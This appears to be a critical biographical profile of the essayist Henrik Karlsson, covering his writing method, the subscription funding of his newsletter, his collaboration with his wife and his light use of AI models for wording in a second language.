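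His 2024 comparison of Jesuit and Montessori schools goes further towards an answer, because it deals with methods that spread to many places. About a third of the people in his biographies had gone to school, most often to Jesuit schools. The Jesuit colleges of early modern Europe and Montessori classrooms teach very differently, but Karlsson argues in *Culture Studies* that both give students a distinctive culture as well as a curriculum, and that the students then pass that culture on.

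He begins with his own schooling. He spent 520 classroom hours on Spanish but can only count to 39. English got fewer hours, but his friends valued it because it was the language of films, video games and internet forums. He argues that a school wastes energy on friction when pupils' values conflict with what it wants to teach. The example only partly supports this, because films and games also gave him far more practice in English than lessons could.

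Karlsson presented *Learning cultures* as part of a series with his essays on childhoods and AI tutors. He asked people trying to expand new kinds of schools to send him their observations, and said he was thinking of AI systems that filter and moderate communities.

### Self-cultivation

Nine of Karlsson's ten most popular essays of 2024 were about how to live more fully. The top ten included "Everything that turned out well in my life followed the same design process" and an essay whose title begins "Almost everyone I've met", in which he urges people to think harder about their priorities. This bothered Karlsson because he dislikes self-help. He doubted that he had useful advice for people whose lives were very different from his, and he found the genre's idea of a good life "limited, self-centered, and unambitious".

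Johanna suggested that Karlsson's subject was self-cultivation, the ideal Germans call Bildung. To him, this means developing both the ability to get things done and the ability to feel, through art and openness to other people. He thinks people who care only about achievement get drawn into dull competitions for status, while those who only examine their feelings stay stuck and are aware of it.

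He prefers subjects that affect his own life, because he will suffer the consequences if he is wrong. He avoids politics because he would get no such feedback there. This is a sensible way to check whether an idea works for him, but it doesn't show whether the idea works for "almost everyone I've met", a phrase from a title that readers could fairly take as advice. His writing differs from self-help mainly in what he wants people to aim for.

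### Paying for the essays

Karlsson first let readers pay in 2023. He feared that money would pull him away from his long-term goals, and at first it was stressful. Then he found that he often admired the work of the people who paid, and he felt freer to be personal with them. Paying subscribers received twice as many essays, but he said subscriptions were mainly meant to fund essays that everyone could read for free. He offered discounts or free access to anyone who could not afford to pay. In 2023 he used up savings so that he could work part-time, and by December it looked as if subscriptions would let him continue.

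In 2024 he made a routine of writing and studying for four hours early in the morning before going to work at an art gallery. At the start of the year he projected in a spreadsheet that the newsletter could become his main income by summer. He was not sure he wanted that, having seen friends rush into full-time creative work and waste their talent. He spent much of his time reading Aristotle and other philosophers, the newsletter's growth slowed, and he missed his chance to quit in July. By November the newsletter covered rent and food, he had saved some of its earlier income, and he left the gallery.

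In the review he wrote that December, Karlsson said he quit on 23 November, but a year later he wrote that he had handed in his keys on the 20th.

The accounts also differ in mood. In December 2024 he called the year stable and "productively boring", but in 2025 he described the whole period from 2021 as exhausting. The roof leaked and the couple could not afford to repair it, and he saw three films in 1,642 days. They had set a deadline for him to give up writing if it did not pay, but kept postponing it because they were so close. He says they could not admit at the time how tired they were, which is a good reason to read the cheerful annual reviews with caution.

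Karlsson says the newsletter grew by word of mouth. He thinks a writer who can get a piece in front of 20 people who like it enough to tell their friends is "set". His only deliberate marketing was to post a quotation from an old essay two to four times a month, and he recommends spending at least 95 percent of one's time on getting better at the work. But some people who shared his essays had very large audiences, which is help that most writers with 20 enthusiastic readers will not get. On his about page, he mentions the economics blog Marginal Revolution and the front page of Hacker News, and says that Substack featured the newsletter in 2023. One reader arrived through the newsletter of the productivity author Cal Newport.

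Karlsson argues that magazines, grants and university posts each make a certain kind of writing possible, and that none of them would pay for his. Subscriptions did, so he concludes that every new way of funding writers should bring out work that did not exist before. In *Henrik Karlsson Returns to Dialectic*, the podcaster Jackson Dahl reports the same view and notes that Karlsson readily credits Substack with making his life possible.

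His own career fits this well, though the boundaries are less firm than he suggests. The magazine Asterisk published "Culture Studies", a long essay on his usual themes. His about page also lists WIRED and The Spectator, without titles or dates. Magazines were willing to publish him by then, but he had first needed another way to find readers.

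## Writing full time, 2024 to 2026

Karlsson had expected to be full of energy once he left the gallery, but he wrote a year later that he had been "wrung out, empty, and sad" for three months. Then he and Johanna began reading books together and talking for several hours a day. He says his 2025 essays came out of those conversations, and that he put fewer restrictions on what he could write.

By the summer of 2025 he was working from seven to three, six days a week, in a room in the farm's old stable. In the How I Write interview, released on 13 August 2025, he said he spent at least half his days without the internet and did much of his writing on paper or aloud while walking. He wants to forget that anyone will read his writing. When he remembers, he catches himself adding a line because it makes him look cute, and stopping to cross it out breaks his momentum. Audiences had influenced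 his poems in the same way years earlier.

### Johanna Karlsson's part

Most posts carry only Karlsson's name, although he has long said that Johanna does research and helps with editing. In *On the preparations before writing an essay*, Karlsson (2026) calls her "my wife and collaborator". The post began when she was starting an essay of her own and asked how he would go about it.

As an editor, she spends little time on individual words. Karlsson said on How I Write that she will read a draft, suggest throwing most of it out, and pick one interesting point to talk about. They look for a concrete example and may check his claim against the lives in some biographies. She sometimes sits with a draft for several hours to work out why a passage feels wrong. He says their best essays came from what she found in those sessions.

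In 2026 Karlsson also listed her as co-author of two posts, "How not to forget what matters" in June and "On child birth" in July. By mid-November the first had 1,272 likes, more than twice as many as any other post since the start of June. "Four useful questions", published under his name alone in November, is about the questions she asks when he has a problem.

### Readers and recent essays

The latest subscriber figures are second-hand. Matter put the number at over 45,000 in an undated selection of Karlsson's favourite reading, where he mentions a six-year-old daughter, which would fit 2024. A June 2026 copy of dsebastien's notes gives more than 48,000 and states that the newsletter pays all the family's bills. The notes also date his full-time writing to 2020, four years earlier than Karlsson does, so their subscriber figure may not be reliable either. Neither source gives the number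 of paying subscribers.

On 25 June 2026, after two months of activity in the newsletter's chat, Karlsson announced that meetups were planned in 47 cities in 22 countries. He did not say how many people were expected. The meetups extend his idea of the blog post as a search query. He had told Perell that his essays were "summoning a culture" around him, made up of strangers who wrote to him. At a meetup in another country, those strangers could get to know one another without him.

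His most-read essays of 2025 included one on how sustained attention deepens an experience and another on trying to understand a complicated problem before solving it. Many of his 2026 posts are about creative work: being stuck, developing taste, having more interesting ideas, and learning to write by reading closely.

He had also become warier of essays that make large promises. "Childhoods of exceptional people" promised to list the patterns in dozens of lives, and he found such essays painful to write because he had to keep going until he had kept the promise. He now prefers to begin with a small puzzle, such as why almost all his favourite books were never meant for publication, and see where it leads. He had changed his mind about "Looking for Alice" too. Rereading it two and a half years later, he thought at least half the advice was "kind of shady", and that the essay worked because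 readers could feel how much he loved his wife.

### Five stages of an essay

Karlsson's method, as he described it to Perell, has five stages:

1. Explore. He reads, talks and takes notes on a subject for at least a year, until he has a question that he needs to answer for his own sake. This "animating question" does for an essay what a character's desire does for a novel, because it gives the reader a reason to go on.
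2. Collect. He pulls together the journal entries, stories and arguments that bear on the question. They begin to form clusters.
3. Order. He sees the clusters all at once, but a reader will meet them one after another, and each changes how the next one feels. Perell's example was a Van Gogh painting, which looks different once the viewer learns that it was the last he made before killing himself.
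4. Write the core. He types or dictates quickly from start to finish, because sections written separately tend not to fit together.
5. Edit. He revises the draft and adds the opening and the ending last.

The third stage resembles his 2021 account of note-taking. He still sometimes writes some 50 linked notes in Obsidian and looks for a path through them that gives the reader a sense of the whole network.

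But he no longer treats the prose as something to add once the ideas are in order, as he did in 2021 when he proposed having AI write up his notes. In the January 2026 post he compares an essay to a documentary, which the director can edit only after shooting the footage. His footage is rough prose, written at 1,000 words an hour or more, along with journal excerpts, transcribed conversations and comments on quotations. His example is the opening of Werner Herzog's *Into the Abyss*, an interview with a reverend who is about to accompany a man to his execution. Herzog could not have known from a one-line summary that the scene belonged in the film, because it belongs there for a story the reverend tells about a squirrel and for his face as he tells it. Karlsson likewise sees little point in outlining an essay until he has written full-length sketches of the ideas.

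Karlsson has doubts about following any method closely. *How I write essays* (Karlsson, 2024) sets out an earlier version of his method in nine steps, drawn from the essays he was happiest with. He then followed the steps for two months and wrote six essays, which were more consistently good. He decided this was a problem because, he argues, a few outstanding essays create almost all the value, and a method that makes the results more alike removes the best along with the worst.

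That is plausible, but six essays judged by their author are not enough to show it. If outstanding essays are rare, he could easily have written six without producing one, whatever his method. He kept the steps as a first approximation but concluded that he almost always has to depart from them at some point.

### Looking at the thing described

Karlsson's habit of testing drafts against three or four real cases works at every stage. He compares it to painting a still life, where the painter looks at the object, makes a mark and looks again. For practice, he describes a plant in front of him and keeps correcting the description. He may write that a flower is white, then notice that its middle is another colour. He had been reading the diary of the painter Eugène Delacroix, who recorded shadows as yellow or purple where Karlsson would have assumed they were black.

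To work through ideas, he interviews himself in the margins of his notebook. He asks what he means by a sentence and demands three examples. Often the examples don't match the sentence, and he has to write about why. Time also helps, because if he drafts a passage in March and returns to it in June, he has forgotten his original reasons and reads it almost as a second author would.

Karlsson also uses an anecdote about the Swedish poet Tomas Tranströmer to explain where writing comes from. In one of Tranströmer's poems, a razor turns into a helicopter and flies out over the summer. When asked about it, Tranströmer said he had been shaving by an open window one morning and the purr of the razor had sounded like a helicopter. Karlsson used to think this was a funny way of dodging the question, but now takes it as a sincere explanation.

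Three or four well-chosen cases can show that a claim is careless, but they are less useful for showing that it holds widely, particularly when they come from the writer's own life and friends. Karlsson partly makes up for this by looking for cases that do not fit his claims.

### Passing through confusion

Testing an idea this way usually makes the draft worse before it gets better. Karlsson compares it to how Johanna cleans a room, by first dragging everything out. He starts with a simple idea, finds that an assumption is doubtful, brings in an example that does not fit, and ends up understanding less than when he began. If he keeps going, he eventually arrives at a different simple formulation.

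This was the central theme of his second interview with Jackson Dahl for the podcast Dialectic, recorded in Copenhagen in March 2026. Dialectic's notes for their first conversation, from June 2025, are mostly about designing a life through experiments. In the second, according to Dahl, Karlsson described spending three months trying to force an essay to make sense. It was like being lost in the woods, and it was agony as long as he insisted on getting out at once. When he relaxed enough to look around, he began to notice things he could use. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen had told him that a sprawling essay was already half finished.

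Karlsson explains the value of confusion with the idea of a "knowledge shield", a mental model that accounts for most of what a person sees and so leads them to ignore the rest. He told Perell that some accelerated training in the US military tries to prevent knowledge shields from forming. Trainees get case after case with no theory, and each new case disproves the explanation they came up with for the last. He did not name a programme or study. In the Dialectic interview, he said Charles Darwin used a simpler defence, writing down any fact that contradicted his views before he could forget it.

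Nielsen's remark is encouraging, but it doesn't help a writer judge which messy drafts are worth continuing. Karlsson remembers the confusion that led to finished essays, though drafts that sprawled and went nowhere would have felt much the same as he wrote them. His practice of coming back months later is probably a better guide, since by then he can see whether anything has become clearer.

### Criticism by counterexample

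"How to think in writing", from 2024, is Karlsson's most systematic account of how to break an idea on purpose. By the summer of 2023, he was frustrated that the thinking in his essays was so uneven. He recalls reading *Proofs and Refutations*, by the Hungarian philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, that September and spending about six months digesting it.

In Lakatos's book, a teacher and some pupils discuss the rule that, for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pupils attack both the rule and the teacher's proof of it. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, so the rule as stated is false. Lakatos calls this a global counterexample. A local counterexample shows only that a step in the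 proof is wrong, and a better proof may still establish the rule.

Karlsson applies the distinction to everyday beliefs. He first states a belief as a definite claim, without hedging, because a vague claim can change its meaning when challenged. He then "unfolds" it by listing the premises that would make it true, and looks for cases where each premise fails. The list provides more points to criticize, though it does not have to prove anything.

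His main example is the schooling of his elder daughter. Before her birth, he and Johanna had worked as teachers in Sweden and disliked what they saw. He reconstructs their thinking at the time like this:

- Children are naturally motivated to learn, and schools undermine that motivation.
- It is better to study a few subjects deeply than many superficially.
- Children need to attend a school in order to be socialised.
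- The couple should therefore find or start a school that allowed self-directed learning.

The third premise failed when they looked at research and concluded that most homeschooled children have no trouble with socialisation. Without that premise they no longer needed a school, so they left Sweden and taught their daughters at home. In Lakatos's terms, the research was a global counterexample, because it undermined the conclusion as well as the premise.

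Karlsson illustrates a local counterexample with the television series *Breaking Bad*. A teacher says he makes illegal drugs to support his family, although an old friend has offered him money. The excuse is false, but he doesn't stop. He later admits that the work made him feel alive, which is a truer explanation of the same decision.

The schooling example also shows how much the method depends on which premises a person chooses to question. Finding that homeschooled children do well socially removes one reason for using a school, but it does not establish that schools undermine motivation or that these parents would teach better than a school would. Karlsson says he took years to change his mind, partly because homeschooling was taboo in Sweden and he felt revulsion whenever he questioned the premise. He would have noticed the premise sooner with a written list, but he would still have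 had to overcome the revulsion.

Several readers wanted a longer example that followed one idea through many drafts. Karlsson replied that he had considered writing a third part as a single case study but was not sure he could keep it interesting. In *How to think in writing*, the blogger lennxa summarized the essay as advice to make the most concrete case possible and then look for counterexamples. lennxa also mentioned that Gwern labels his essays with how confident he is in them. Such labels would suit Karlsson's published work, since readers can mistake an unhedged claim, useful in a notebook, for a settled opinion.

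In his review of 2024, Karlsson compares the effect of all this writing to OpenAI's finding that year that a language model performs better if it reasons in text before answering. "The longer it writes, the smarter it gets," he writes, and says the same is true of him. He says that putting thoughts on paper, criticising them and rewriting them lets him get more out of a brain that is slowly shrinking with age. He credits a tweet by Nabeel Qureshi with inspiring the comparison.

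Any improvement in Karlsson's thinking seems to come more from rewriting than from how much he writes. He says in "How to think in writing" that most kinds of writing help him little or even get in the way, so writing more would not by itself make him smarter. His impression that he was "a standard deviation more stupid" five years earlier is not based on a measurement. He expects the ability to explain what you want and ask good questions to become more valuable as AI improves, because people who can do this will get more out of capable systems.

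### His own use of AI

Karlsson told Perell that he had been a "power user" of language models since at least a year before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. His essays on GPT-3 support this. By 2025 he found the models incredible for research, but by his estimate he used them for only "maybe like 1%" of the words he published.

Most of that help is with writing in a second language. He describes a word he can't remember and the model supplies it, or he asks whether a sentence is grammatical. When a phrase bothers him, he may ask for ten versions. He also keeps a prompt listing words he overuses and other bad habits, and has a model check his drafts for them. Outside the essays, he had Claude, Anthropic's model, rank his 2024 posts by a weighted sum of likes, reads and new subscriptions.

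The 1 percent is a guess about wording, so it leaves out much of what AI may contribute, such as finding a source or flagging a repeated word. The grammar checks also fit poorly with his wish for a wilder English, because a model that corrects his grammar will tend to remove borrowings from other languages. When Perell called language models another force for standardisation, Karlsson answered that a global language ought to take in odd grammar from Turkish and words from Persian.

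In 2025, Karlsson said he was disappointed by what people had made with AI. He had come across some interesting images and music but no good literature, although he felt it should be possible. It is unclear whether he still thinks so. On 24 September 2026 he published "The hyperlocal", subtitled "Notes on art, machine intelligence, and paying attention to one's immediate environment", but the subtitle doesn't indicate his opinion.

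He has said little in these years about where AI is heading. In the 2024 review he says that he has turned 35 and never plans to retire, which leaves him "between . . . five and 500 years" of writing, "depending on how AI pans out". He does not explain either number. He avoids politics because he gets too little feedback there on his judgment, but he does not say whether he thinks the same is true of the future of AI.
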